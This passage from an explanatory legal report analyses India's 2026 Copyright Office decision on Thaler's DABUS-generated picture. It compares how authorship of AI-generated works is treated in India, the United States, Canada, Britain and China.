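The initiator reading is weak on its own because it would make anyone who pressed a button an author. Paragraphs 98 and 105 add that the person's acts must be specific to the work and that their relationship to it must be substantial. With these requirements, the reading is probably the best account of what the Registrar decided. It fits the result, gives the clause an effect and doesn't make every computer owner an author. But he did not say how substantial the relationship must be, and *India opens copyright door to AI works, rejects AI authors* (Patel, 2026)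 reported that the decision leaves the necessary degree of human involvement unresolved.

### Three invented examples

Few people who make pictures with AI have built the system and taken the photographs it learned from. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, points out that the Registrar could find an author fairly easily because of Thaler's "unusually extensive involvement". Businesses that use other companies' tools still don't know when prompting, selecting or editing amounts to authorship. Thaler, who insists that he did not make his picture, may therefore have a stronger claim to authorship than many people who say they made theirs.

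The following examples only illustrate where the mastermind and initiator readings differ. In paragraph 23, the Registrar confined his decision to the facts of Thaler's application and said that human involvement may vary "from one system and one work to another".

**One line of text.** Asha types "a fishing village at dusk" into a commercial image generator and keeps the first picture it produces.

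On the initiator reading, Asha is the author. She wanted a picture and started the process, and the picture would not exist otherwise. The company that built the generator did many of the things Thaler did, such as designing and training the system. But it had no part in this particular picture, and under paragraph 98 building the system is not enough.

Under the mastermind reading, there is no author. Asha chose the subject, but neither she nor anyone at the company chose the viewpoint, the colours or the arrangement of the boats. In the newspaper commentary *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, Mishra (2026) likewise considers a generic prompt such as "draw a landscape" unlikely to be enough for copyright.

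Asha specified in advance what her picture would show, which Thaler says he did not do. She may therefore have a better claim than he does to have influenced the particular picture, although his claim is stronger on almost everything else. The Registrar gave no guidance on how to weigh a little influence over one picture against a lot of influence over the system that made it.

If nobody is the author, nobody is the first owner under Section 17, and a shop could probably print Asha's village image on T-shirts without asking her. Even if she is the author, her claim might fail for lack of originality. The Registrar based the finding on originality partly on a person having supplied and curated the inputs, and Asha supplied only five words.

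Joseph, an artist, uploads thirty of his own photographs of Kochi harbour to an image generator. He adjusts how closely the output follows them, generates forty pictures and chooses one.

Both readings probably make Joseph the author. He started the process, and his photographs and settings influenced how the picture looks. He also looked at the possible results and rejected thirty-nine other compositions, so he is closer to Sarony than Thaler is in this respect. Mishra also thinks a carefully directed and repeatedly refined process is more likely to qualify, though she leaves the courts to draw the line.

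Joseph's claim is weaker on the mastermind reading if his photographs had little influence on the picture. Choosing one image out of forty is then more like picking a postcard from a rack than composing one. Singhal describes a spectrum from fully autonomous works to works made with AI as a tool. She places careful prompting and selection in the contested middle, where she says the dispute is over whether the person's contribution or the model's is dominant.

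The two readings can also make different people the author. Suppose Leela has the idea for the picture, uploads Joseph's photographs with his permission, configures the generator and starts it. Joseph joins her only when the first results appear, changes the settings and chooses the final picture. Leela is the initiator, while Joseph is closer to the mastermind. The Registrar wrote that the Act gives authorship to "a single person" for each category of work, so on that view only one of them could be the author. They would be wise to sign an agreement about the copyright before they start.

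A travel company's software reads its new hotel listings every night, writes a prompt for each hotel, generates an image and publishes it without any employee looking at it first. A year later, a rival copies one of the images.

On the mastermind reading, this image almost certainly has no author. The engineer who set up the software might qualify if they wrote a template detailed enough to fix the composition and colours of every image.

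The initiator reading points to the company or the engineer, but the answer is still uncertain. The engineer may have left the company before the hotel was listed, so it is hard to identify anything the engineer did that is connected with this particular image. Under paragraph 127, being involved before an autonomous process starts is not enough. The company has a somewhat better argument, because it supplied the listing that the image illustrates and decided what the software was for. It would then have to show that a company can be the author of a computer-generated work, which the Registrar did not have to decide. If the engineer is the author, the company would normally own the copyright as the employer.

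Thaler's description of DABUS is close to this example. He says that he set up a system, gave it material and let it run, and that nobody chose the composition. The more he emphasises its autonomy, the more he resembles the travel company and the harder it is to identify anything he did for this particular picture. His argument for naming DABUS could therefore leave the picture with no author.

People who want copyright in AI-generated pictures have the opposite incentive, and would benefit from keeping their source photographs, settings and rejected versions to show what they contributed to each picture. The Registrar accepted Thaler's account of how his picture was made, and no rival was there to dispute it. In court, an opponent would dispute such an account, much as one defendant in the Delhi High Court's case about the Suno song challenged the seller's title to it.

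## Why was the application rejected if Thaler could be the author?

The Registrar rejected the application because it named DABUS as author and Thaler as owner, and he found no way under the Act for the copyright to pass from DABUS to Thaler. The Registrar had already decided that Thaler caused the picture to be created and so could be its author. But Thaler would not name himself as author unless the Office also recognised DABUS as the picture's generator, and the Registrar would not make the change for him.

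### From author to owner

The chain of title is the series of steps that lead from a work's author to its present owner. A publisher who licenses a picture should check this chain. In India it begins with Section 17, which makes the author the first owner unless one of its exceptions applies. Anyone else who claims the copyright has to show either an exception or a transfer.

Thaler's application failed on the question of first ownership. If DABUS is the author, Section 17 makes it the first owner, but Thaler had conceded that DABUS cannot own anything.

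The exception for employees did not help Thaler because it applies to work made under a contract of service or apprenticeship, and DABUS cannot enter into a contract. In May 2026 the Indian Copyright Office described his claim as "akin to a work-for-hire doctrine", a reference to the American rule that treats an employer as the author of an employee's work. Hariharan, the amicus curiae, replied that Indian law has no such doctrine for someone who merely owns or controls the tool that made a work.

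Thaler relied instead on "the principle underlying" Section 17(b), the exception for commissioned works such as portraits. He argued that the person who requests a work can be its first owner without any transfer from its maker. That is true of portraits, but Hariharan pointed out that the clause covers only certain kinds of work, and only if made for "valuable consideration", which usually means payment. Nobody paid DABUS for the picture, and DABUS could not have accepted payment.

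The Registrar did not discuss Section 17(b) in his findings. When he quoted Section 17, he replaced clause (b) with a row of dots, and he later wrote only that Thaler had established no exception. Hariharan argued that the clause covers only the categories it lists, but Intepat mistakenly reports this as the Registrar's holding. Addressing the clause would probably not have changed the result, but it was the only exception Thaler had invoked, and he was entitled to a ruling on it.

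The remaining possibility was a transfer of copyright. Under Section 18 an owner can assign copyright, and under Section 19 the assignment is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the owner or an authorised agent. The document must identify the work and state which rights it transfers, for how long, in what territory and for what payment. If it gives no period, the Act sets it at five years, and if it gives no territory, the assignment covers India. The Registrar noted that these defaults can fill gaps in an assignment only if one exists.

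Section 18 also allows people to assign copyright in works that do not exist yet, so a human artist could have signed the rights over to Thaler before starting the picture. DABUS could not have signed an assignment before or after making the picture. Thaler could hardly have signed as its agent either, since an agent acts on someone else's authority and DABUS has no authority to give. Nanda and Subramanian call the result a "dead-end".

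### Does owning the machine help?

Thaler replied that he did not need a transfer because the copyright had belonged to him from the beginning. He had conceived, built, configured and trained DABUS, he owned it, and it had produced the picture only because of what he had done. Nobody else claimed the copyright. In his view, DABUS's name in the author column would only record where the picture came from.

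The Registrar held that owning a computer does not, "without more", give anyone the copyright in what it generates. The contrary argument has some intuitive appeal, because a person who owns an apple tree usually owns the apples. But copyright in India exists only as the Act provides, and ownership under the Act starts with the author, not the owner of the equipment. A shop that hires out a camera, for example, does not own its customers' photographs.

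India's Patent Office took a similar view of inventions in the DABUS patent case. It held that owning an AI system, its source code or its hardware does not establish inventorship, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *India's Patent Office rejects AI inventor* (2026).

The Registrar also thought it made no difference that nobody else claimed the picture. An applicant still has to show that the proposed entry is consistent with the Act. This seems right, since other people may rely on the entry for decades and a rival claimant could appear at any time.

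The rest of Thaler's reply is stronger, but it supports an application that names him as the author. In the Registrar's view, what Thaler did to produce the picture made him its author, and an author needs neither an exception nor an assignment. He therefore has a good claim to the copyright if he stops saying that DABUS is the author.

The Registrar rejected only the claim as Thaler had framed it, as paragraphs 169 and 172 make clear. In paragraph 176, however, the Registrar wrote that Thaler had "failed to establish a legally sustainable basis" for claiming ownership, which, read alone, suggests that Thaler does not own the copyright at all. It is therefore risky to copy the picture in reliance on that paragraph alone.

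### The offer of 24 June

At the third hearing, on 24 June 2026, the Registrar gave Thaler a chance to amend the application to name himself as author. Thaler declined. According to the decision, his side would accept him as author only "subject to DABUS being officially recognised as generator" through a remark in the register or on the certificate.

Abbott described this more favourably in September. He wrote that Thaler's team "had proposed instead naming" Thaler as author, while explaining that the work was AI-generated. He appears to mean the same offer but leaves out the condition. The Registrar's account is probably more reliable, because he also recorded that Thaler never filed an amended form. Filing one would have shown that Thaler would accept registration with or without the remark.

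Press coverage also varied on this point. On the day of the decision, Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reported that Thaler had "refused to amend the authorship details". Thyagarajan's November report said more precisely that Thaler had declined to amend them "unconditionally".

Abbott called the ground for rejection "a separate procedural issue". The Registrar called it a "substantive defect", because the application separated the author from the owner in a way the law does not allow. But Abbott has a point, because Thaler could have fixed the defect by changing one entry on a form.

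The Registrar gave two reasons for not changing that entry himself. He could point out a defect and let the applicant correct it, but he could not "unilaterally substitute a different author". He also could not compel Thaler to seek a registration that Thaler had declined. An applicant verifies the particulars by vouching that they are true. If the Registrar had written in Thaler's name, the register would have contained a claim that Thaler disputed.

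### The "Remarks" column

The refusal to add a note about DABUS is harder to defend. The prescribed Form XIII has a column headed "Remarks, if any", and Thaler's side argued that the Office had discretion to use it in the interests of full disclosure. The Registrar refused for several reasons:

- The application still named DABUS as author.
- Thaler had not made a separate request that set out the proposed wording and its legal basis.
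- He had made the note a condition of naming himself as author.
- A remark cannot give an AI system authorship, ownership or any other legal status, even indirectly.

Most of these reasons concern how Thaler asked for the note, and only the last concerns what it would say. A plain statement that DABUS generated the picture would not give DABUS any status, just as a note that a photographer used a Leica gives the camera no rights.

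In paragraph 183 the Registrar accepted that a neutral note might be possible, identifying DABUS "solely as the technological system through which the work was generated". The Registrar promised to consider a request for such a note but did not say that the rules allow it. The note would be very close to the one that paragraph 177 says Thaler had already asked for. The main difference is that Thaler would have to accept being the author whether or not he got the note.

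The Registrar could have asked for a draft before deciding. He had already sent Thaler two rounds of written questions, and nearly ten weeks passed between the last hearing and the decision. Thaler's lawyers could also have sent him a draft. The decision does not record that either side tried.

### Why did Thaler refuse?

Thaler wanted a note because he was concerned about taking credit for a picture he did not compose. That concern does not fully explain why he turned down registration without the note, since he could have accepted it and asked for the note afterwards.

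A better explanation is that Thaler wanted AI recognised as an author, an aim his lawyer Chirag Ahluwalia had described to ThePrint. A certificate in Thaler's name would have ended the application without a ruling in favour of AI authorship, but he could appeal against a rejection. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *India Copyrght Office rules Thaler, not AI, can be author* (2026), a blog post on the decision, notes that he had used the same strategy in the United States.

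Thaler may also have been thinking of his patent appeal, in which he argues that DABUS can be an inventor. The tests for authors and inventors differ, but it might have been awkward for him to accept authorship of one DABUS output while denying that he invented others.

Some reports from spring 2026 describe Thaler's aim differently. Mondaq's commentary says he had argued that he was "the deemed author under Indian law" because he built, owned and operated DABUS. MediaNews4U (2026) describes him as "positioning the creator of the system as the rightful author", but adds that in 2023 he rejected the Office's request to name a natural person. If these reports are right, Thaler had argued for the result he turned down in June.

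Bar and Bench's *Can AI artwork get copyright?* reports Thaler's argument that authorship "may vest in the person who causes the work to be created", but does not say whether he meant himself or DABUS.

The August decision supports the cautious version. In the arguments it records, Thaler consistently calls DABUS the immediate cause of the picture and asks for DABUS to be named as author. The other reports may have assumed that because Thaler relied on Section 2(d)(vi), he was claiming to be the "person" in it, which is the natural way to read the clause. His lawyers may also have put the case differently in their 2023 reply, when they had to explain why the copyright was his. His position is easy to misread because he relies on his own role to claim the copyright but plays it down when arguing about who the author is.

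### Should a register mention AI?

The Registrar considered the register's main purpose to be legal certainty about who can license a work. He said the register was "not merely a record of the technological process" behind the work.

The Office already had doubts about an earlier entry that named a machine, the "Suryast" registration with RAGHAV as co-author. Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork* reports that the entry listed Thaler's lead counsel, Ankit Sahni, as the owner and the other author. That entry was less defective than the one Thaler wanted, because Sahni is a person and could be the first owner of the copyright. But it was unclear whether RAGHAV was supposed to have a share.

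The same picture has led to a dispute over Canada's copyright register. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues in its court filing that correcting the picture's entry would give Canadians "certainty over the copyright status of AI-generated outputs".

An entry can also mislead by leaving the machine out. Nanda and Subramanian argue that India should see value in disclosure, citing American practice as an example. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and to identify what a human contributed. The registration then covers only the human contribution. For instance, if somebody writes a children's story and illustrates it with an image generator, the registration can cover the text but not the unaltered pictures.

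They add that the Registrar's own reasoning supports disclosure, because if the public relies on the register, its accuracy and completeness matter to people other than the applicant. A factual note would also let the Registrar avoid deciding whether the AI system was an author.

On the Registrar's reading of the Act, the AI-generated parts of a work can have copyright too, so India could not simply copy the American rule, which separates the protected parts from the unprotected ones. An Indian note would instead show which definition of "author" the applicant relies on. If the register lists Thaler as the author of an artistic work with no further detail, a publisher challenging his copyright would have to disprove the entry without knowing that it depended on his having caused a computer to generate the picture. This problem seems a better reason for the note than Thaler's concern about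 undeserved credit.

A disclosure rule would be hard to enforce because a registry has no good way to check what applicants tell it about AI. The rule would mainly expose honest applicants to challenges that less honest ones avoid. The Registrar said that a general rule on disclosure might need a uniform policy or new forms, and that one application could not settle the matter. That is a fair reason not to require disclosure from everyone, but a weak reason to refuse a note that an applicant has volunteered.

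### What could Thaler still file?

The decision leaves Thaler free to pursue any remedy the law allows, using particulars that correctly identify the author and the basis of ownership. ChatGPT Is Eating the World takes this to mean that he can refile, while Intepat points out that the Registrar did not specify a procedure.

The simplest course would be a new application naming Thaler as both author and owner. He would not need an assignment or a no-objection certificate from DABUS. He could also separately request a remark with exact wording, such as "generated using the DABUS system", though the Office might refuse it.

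A new application would not be registered automatically, since other people could object and the finding of originality covers only the first application. But the Office would struggle to justify refusing it on the same evidence, because it has already found that the picture is original and that Thaler can be its author. Thaler chose to appeal rather than reapply. At the Office's usual pace, a new application filed in September could have been registered before the High Court's hearing in March 2027, although his last one took far longer.

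## How have other countries treated this picture and similar ones?

The United States refused to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" because it has no human author, and Thaler lost every appeal. On nearly the same facts, India's Registrar found that the picture was original and that Thaler could be its author. The outcomes differed mainly because India's Act, unlike the American statute, has a clause on computer-generated works, though Thaler's choice of arguments also mattered.

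Countries have treated similar pictures differently. Thaler's lawyer Ankit Sahni has tried to register "Suryast", which he made with an AI app, in India, the United States and Canada. Chinese courts have protected some AI-generated pictures because of the user's choices. Britain has a clause much like India's, but its government now proposes to remove it.

### The American refusals

The US Copyright Office turned Thaler down in August 2019 because "a human being did not create the work". He twice asked it to reconsider, the second time before its Review Board. Each time he agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and argued that the law should not require any. He complained that the Office was relying on judgments "from the Gilded Age", such as the 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde.

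Thaler then sued. A federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 August 2023, according to Managing IP's *No copyright for AI-generated art, US judge rules*. Judge Beryl Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

In that court Thaler argued for the first time that a human had made the picture, because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Judge Howell held that he had raised this argument too late. It is also hard to reconcile with his later account in India, where he said he gave DABUS no prompt and did not choose the composition.

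Abbott argued the next appeal, which Thaler lost on 18 March 2025. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett wrote for three judges that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human being to author every work "in the first instance". The statute does not define "author", so she inferred the meaning from seven features of it:

1. **Ownership.** Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
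2. **Duration.** Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
3. **Inheritance.** When an author dies, the right to end earlier transfers of the copyright passes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
4. **Transfers.** The owner has to sign a document to transfer copyright.
5. **Nationality.** The statute protects unpublished works whatever the author's "nationality or domicile", which assumes that authors have them.
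6. **Intention.** Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
7. **Machines.** Wherever the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

Judge Millett argued that these provisions make sense together only if authors are human. She did not claim that every author must satisfy each one. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century American married women wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyright.

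The example of married women is slightly awkward for her, because it shows that the law once allowed someone to be an author without being able to own property, which is the status Thaler wanted for his machine. But those women were human, and marriage law determined who held their property, while no rule determines who holds a machine's output.

She also relied on history. The Copyright Office's published rules had required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the statute. In 1978 a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology described the computer as "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. Because that report came two years after the statute, it is weaker evidence of what Congress meant. However, the summaries of the commission's earlier meetings don't treat computers as authors either. "Inert instrument" fits modern AI systems poorly,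 but she was asking what "author" meant in 1976.

### Why "work made for hire" failed

Under the American work-for-hire rule, which India lacks, the employer is "considered the author" of an employee's work. Thaler argued that his machine was in effect his employee. He also argued that authors need not be human, because companies can be authors under this rule.

The Copyright Office and the two courts rejected Thaler's work-for-hire argument for different reasons. The Review Board said Thaler had no contract with the machine. Judge Howell said the machine had no copyright to pass on, even if Thaler was its employer. Judge Millett held that the work-for-hire rule covers only "works of authorship", which a human must create, whoever ends up owning them.

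Her reason is the hardest for Thaler to overcome, because a better contract would not help him. She also emphasized the word "considered". In her reading, Congress transferred the human creator's status to the company and avoided saying that the company *is* the author. That answers Thaler's point about companies, at least under the American statute.

### What the American courts left undecided

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the US Constitution also requires human authors, or how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, since Thaler had listed the machine as the only author. It also did not decide whether he was the author because he had made and used the machine. He had given up that argument before the Copyright Office, and his opening brief had one sentence disputing Judge Howell's finding that he had given it up.

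Judge Millett wrote that the author of a work made with AI can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary that welcomed the ruling, therefore predicted that its practical effect would be "thin". Few people who want copyright in an AI-generated picture will insist, as Thaler did, that they had no part in making it.

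According to Reed Smith (2026), the appeals court refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and Thaler went to the Supreme Court that October. In January 2026 the government asked the justices not to take the case, saying it raised no broader question about works created using AI. The justices declined to hear it on 2 March without giving reasons. Their refusal was not a ruling on who was right, so Bomboy (2026) goes too far in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* by writing that the Supreme Court had "agreed" with the government and the appeals court. Other federal appeals courts can still disagree with the D.C. Circuit, though none seems likely to accept a machine as an author.

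### The same facts under Indian law

The table follows the case through both systems.

| Step | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute mention computer-generated works? | No | Yes, in Section 2(d)(vi) |
| What did the decision-makers ask first? | Whether a human being was the author | Whether the picture was original |
| Did they decide whether Thaler could be the author? | No, because he raised it too late | Yes, although he argued that DABUS was the author |
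| What followed from naming the machine? | The picture had no human author, so the Office could not register it | The application was defective, but Thaler could file another |

The first row matters most because four of Judge Millett's seven grounds have close counterparts in the Indian Act. That Act also makes the author the first owner, measures the ordinary term by the author's life, requires a signature for transfers and sometimes makes copyright depend on the author's nationality. An Indian court could therefore follow much of her reasoning to exclude DABUS as an author. But her seventh ground does not apply in India, because Section 2(d)(vi) expressly covers computer-generated works and says who their author is. Her point about the word "considered" does not apply either, since an Indian film company is the author of its film in its own right.

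When Congress passed the US Copyright Act in 1976, the Copyright Office already required a human author, and Congress made no provision for computer-generated works. India's Parliament added its clause on such works in 1994, when Britain already had a law covering them.

The third row has more to do with procedure. The American courts were reviewing the Copyright Office's decision on the case Thaler gave it, and he had told the Office that no human was the author. When he later argued that he was the author himself, the courts held that he had raised the point too late. The Indian Registrar was deciding the application for the first time. He asked who had built, trained and started DABUS, and concluded from the answers that Thaler was the author, although Thaler had argued that he was not.

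The two countries might still disagree if Thaler named himself as author in a new American application. Judge Millett's remark about people who create or operate AI would help him, but the Copyright Office looks for human control over a picture's expressive elements, such as its composition and colours, and Thaler says he had none. He would probably lose unless he changed his account of how the picture was made.

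### Did the American courts merge two questions?

Nanda and Subramanian prefer the Registrar's approach to the American one. They object that once an American court finds no human author, it never examines whether the picture is original.

This fits Judge Howell's ruling fairly well. She wrote that the statute requires "an originator with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", which makes the question of who made a work part of the question of whether it is original. It fits the appeals court's ruling less well. Judge Millett decided the case on authorship, so she had no need to go further, and she did not say that the picture was unoriginal.

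American judges also have a reason for linking originality and authorship, because their statute protects "original works of authorship" in a single phrase. Section 13 of the Indian Act protects "original" artistic works, while another section covers authorship. The Registrar therefore had more room to separate the two questions, but he then had to explain whose creativity made the picture original, and he did not do so clearly. The American approach avoids that difficulty but gives very little guidance on pictures such as Suryast, whose maker used AI and also claims to be the author.

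### How Sahni made Suryast

Suryast shows a building under a sunset in the manner of Vincent van Gogh. Sahni made it with an app called RAGHAV, which performs "neural style transfer", meaning that it redraws the content of one image in the style of another. He gave it three things:

- a base image, which was his own photograph of the sunset
- a style image, van Gogh's *The Starry Night*
- a number that set how strongly to apply the style.

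Sahni told American officials that RAGHAV's developers first trained a neural network to recognise images, using a collection of about 14 million, and then trained it to transfer styles. The app generates a new image from features of both pictures, rather than laying one over the other like a filter. Sahni did not edit the result.

Music Publishers Canada (2026) says Sahni developed the app, but CIPPIC names Raghav Gupta as its creator, and Sahni never told the American officials that he had developed it. Gupta is the more likely developer, especially given the app's name.

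This makes Suryast nearly the reverse of Thaler's picture. Thaler built the system and says he left the composition to it. Sahni apparently did not build the system he used, but he took the photograph on which the picture is based and chose the style.

### Suryast in India and the United States

The Indian Copyright Office registered Suryast in 2020 with RAGHAV as co-author and later issued a withdrawal notice. After the final American refusal in December 2023, however, Chawla reported in *Ankit Sahni’s AI “Co-authored” Artwork Denied Registration by US* that the picture was still on the Indian register. It is unclear whether the Office has removed it since.

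Under the Registrar's reasoning in Thaler's case, Sahni could probably be the author of Suryast, because his photograph and settings are closely connected with that one picture. RAGHAV could not be a co-author, so the Indian entry seems correct in listing Sahni but not in listing RAGHAV.

Sahni applied in the United States on 1 December 2021. His form gave RAGHAV's "year born" as 2020 and described its contribution as a work made for hire. The Copyright Office refused the application in 2022. Sahni then offered to remove RAGHAV and be listed as the only author, a change Thaler would not make in India. The Office replied that this would not help, because the picture did not contain enough human authorship.

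The U.S. Copyright Office issued its final refusal in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). The Review Board treated the photograph as a separate work with its own author, and asked only whether Sahni had created what was new in Suryast. It decided that RAGHAV had created the new material, because the app determined how to combine the two images. The Board considered Sahni's contribution, the idea of rendering his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*, unprotected because copyright does not cover ideas. It also found his choice of a single number for the strength of the style too trivial to count.

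Sahni had also changed his description of the app. He first told the Office that RAGHAV's contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. After two refusals, he called RAGHAV an "assistive software tool", comparable to a camera or photo-editing software. The Board noticed the conflict and preferred the earlier description.

The Board's reasoning is weaker on the layout. It wrote that Sahni did not control where the sunset, clouds and building would appear. But it also accepted that RAGHAV is designed to keep the content of the base image, so the photograph must have influenced the layout a good deal. Sahni had less control over the colours and brushstrokes, which came from van Gogh and the app.

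The U.S. Copyright Office's later guidance, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), gives Sahni some support. It concludes that authors keep copyright in their own work where it is "perceptible" in an AI-generated output, but that prompts alone do not give users enough control, at least with the technology then generally available. Sahni's photograph is much more than a prompt. However, copyright in the parts of the photograph that remain visible does not amount to copyright in the whole picture.

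*Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) reports that Suryast U.S. Enterprises sued the US Copyright Office in a federal court in California on 8 May 2026. The company argues that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI without properly considering how Sahni made the picture. Even if the company wins, the court might only tell the Office to reconsider.

A case in Colorado may produce an answer sooner. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the artist Allen claims copyright in an image made with more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney and then refined in Photoshop. Allen says the Office is stricter with AI users than with photographers, who get copyright even when chance affects the result. The government replies that the prompts were only ideas, and that Allen could have registered the Photoshop changes alone. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Sahni may have a stronger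 case on the facts than Allen, because Sahni started from his own photograph. Both sides in *Allen* had finished their main written arguments by May 2026.

### Suryast in Canada

Canada registered Suryast on 1 December 2021, the day Sahni applied in the United States, and listed him and RAGHAV as co-authors. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office issues certificates for online applications automatically and does not check what applicants write, so the registration was not a decision in favour of AI authorship. When CIPPIC, the technology law clinic in Ottawa, complained about the entry, the Office would not change it and suggested going to court.

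On 8 July 2024, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to cancel or correct the registration. It argues that only a human can be an author, that Sahni's selection of inputs was trivial, and that the picture therefore has no copyright. It adds that an AI system cannot exercise "skill and judgment", which Canadian law requires for originality.

Sahni defends the entry as an honest record of how he made the picture. He says he used skill and judgment in taking the photograph, while RAGHAV made its own contribution by interpreting it. This account is closer to what he first told the Americans than to his later description of RAGHAV as a tool. He also argues that Canadian law already recognises non-human "makers" of films, much as Thaler's lawyers cited film companies in the Indian case.

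As of early December 2026, the Federal Court does not appear to have ruled. In June it allowed Music Publishers Canada, an industry association, to take part in the case, and the association filed its arguments on 15 July. The association agrees with CIPPIC that an AI tool cannot be an author. But it wants courts to look at each work and protect it if a human contributed enough skill and judgment, so that its members could still claim copyright in songs they make with AI.

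The court may never reach these questions. Canadian law lets an "interested person" challenge a registration, and CIPPIC has no competing claim to the picture. *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author Make For...* (HPK, 2026), a post on a Canadian copyright blog, calls the application "apparently unprecedented". If the judge decides that CIPPIC has no right to bring the application, the entry could remain without a ruling on RAGHAV.

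A Canadian ruling on originality would interest Indian courts more than the American judgments do, though it would not bind them. India's Supreme Court took its "skill and judgment" test in *Modak* largely from Canada, so a Canadian judge would be deciding whether a machine can meet nearly the same standard.

### Britain's clause and India's

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has the clause most like Section 2(d)(vi). Lord Young, the minister responsible, called the bill "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The government wanted to encourage investment in AI, and also had in mind computer output such as weather maps and statistical data.

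The two clauses cover the same four kinds of work but differ in several ways:

| | Britain, section 9(3) | India, Section 2(d)(vi) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "computer-generated" | Generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author" | Not defined |
| Author | Whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" | "The person who causes the work to be created" |
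| Length of copyright | 50 years from creation | The author's life plus 60 years |

The British wording seems to suit an organiser, such as someone who pays for a system and has others run it. "Causes" could cover that person too, but it also allows the argument about immediate and earlier causes that Thaler's lawyers made.

Under British law, this person also "shall be taken to be" the author. With this phrase, the law openly assigns a label to somebody who may not have composed anything. If India's clause had the same phrase, Thaler would find it harder to say that entering his name would give him credit for DABUS's picture.

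The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent contradiction in the British definition. Section 9(3) covers only original works, and British courts now require an original work to be its author's "own intellectual creation" and show a "personal touch". A work with no human author can hardly meet that test. The government doubts that a court would treat the clause as having no effect, but cannot say what an original work by a machine alone would look like.

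India has a milder version of the same problem. Nothing in section 2(d)(vi) requires a computer-generated work to have no human author, so a court can look for originality in what a person did before or during the process. The test in *Modak* also requires skill, judgment and a little creativity, but not a personal touch. The Registrar could therefore find Thaler's picture original without contradicting the Act's wording, even though his reasons were incomplete.

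The British government is more definite than the Registrar about ordinary users. Its March 2026 report, published before the Registrar ruled on Thaler's picture, says that when someone prompts a general-purpose AI system, the author under section 9(3) will usually be the person who typed the prompt. British courts have hardly tested this, and the government says the similar laws in India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have hardly been tested either.

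### Will Britain keep section 9(3)?

The British government proposes to remove the clause. In its report of 18 March 2026, it said that copyright should reward human creativity and that it had found little evidence of anyone using the clause. Producing work by computer was difficult and expensive in the 1980s, but AI systems now do it cheaply and in large quantities, so the government doubts that people need copyright as an incentive. It also pointed out that the United States and China attract more AI investment without such a clause.

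Most respondents to its consultation agreed. In the online survey, 78% of those who responded on this subject did not want to keep the current protection. Many of them worked in the creative industries and had an interest in less competition from AI, but AI companies did little to defend the clause either. OpenAI said removal would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate.

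Section 9(3) stays in force until Parliament changes it. The government proposes to remove the clause only if no evidence of its "ongoing value" appears, and it will keep monitoring how people use it. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post from the legal blog IPKat, sums this up as keeping the clause under review with a preference for removing it.

Removing the British clause would still leave protection for works that people make with AI's help, as long as the creativity is human. But a picture made as Thaler describes would lose its best route to British copyright. India's similar clause would not change, though Indian judges would be less likely to have British decisions to guide them.

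### China and the user's choices

China has no clause on computer-generated works, but its courts have protected some AI-generated pictures under ordinary copyright rules. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, Li made an image with a generative AI tool and shared it online, and Liu then posted it. The court held that Li had copyright in the image because Li had determined certain details of it through the prompts, and that Liu had infringed that copyright.

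A US official would probably have treated those prompts as ideas, whereas the Chinese court saw them as choices that had affected the picture. Both asked what the user had contributed to this image, but they disagreed about how much was enough.

The UK government also describes another Chinese case with the same result. The plaintiff generated an image with AI, then changed it with editing software. Two businesses used the image and an adaptation of it without permission, and the court made both pay compensation. This ruling is easier to defend than the one in Li's case, since even the US Copyright Office accepts that copyright can protect creative changes to an AI-generated picture. The two cases don't mean that China protects every AI-generated picture, as the British report says only that claimants have won "some" of the cases.

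Neither ruling would help Thaler much. Li won by showing choices about the details of one image, and Thaler says he made none. An Indian user with a record of careful prompts could cite *Li* as an example of what might count as causing a picture to be created, though the Chinese court applied a different statute.

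## What does the appeal put before the Delhi High Court?

Thaler can use the appeal to ask the High Court whether the Registrar was right to reject his application, which he could not do in April because there was no decision to challenge. On 26 November 2026 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav asked for a response to the appeal and listed it for March 2027, Thyagarajan reported. The same four lawyers represent Thaler in the appeal as before the Registrar.

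Neither the judge's order nor Thaler's grounds of appeal appears to be public, so it is uncertain what he is asking for. Bar and Bench reported in its headline that the court would examine whether AI can be an author. But Abbott had written on 3 September that the planned appeal would seek recognition of Thaler himself as "the author and producer", which is nearly the opposite request. The Act uses "producer" for films and sound recordings, not pictures, so Abbott may have meant the word loosely.

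The Registrar has already found that Thaler can be the author, so if Abbott's description still holds, the two sides disagree mainly about the note about DABUS. Thaler could probably get a certificate sooner by filing again. But a High Court ruling would be more useful to someone running test cases, because it would bind the Registrar, whereas the Registrar's finding does not bind any court.

### An appeal under Section 72

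Under section 72 of the Act, anyone aggrieved by a final decision of the Registrar has three months to appeal to the High Court, so Thaler had until the end of November.

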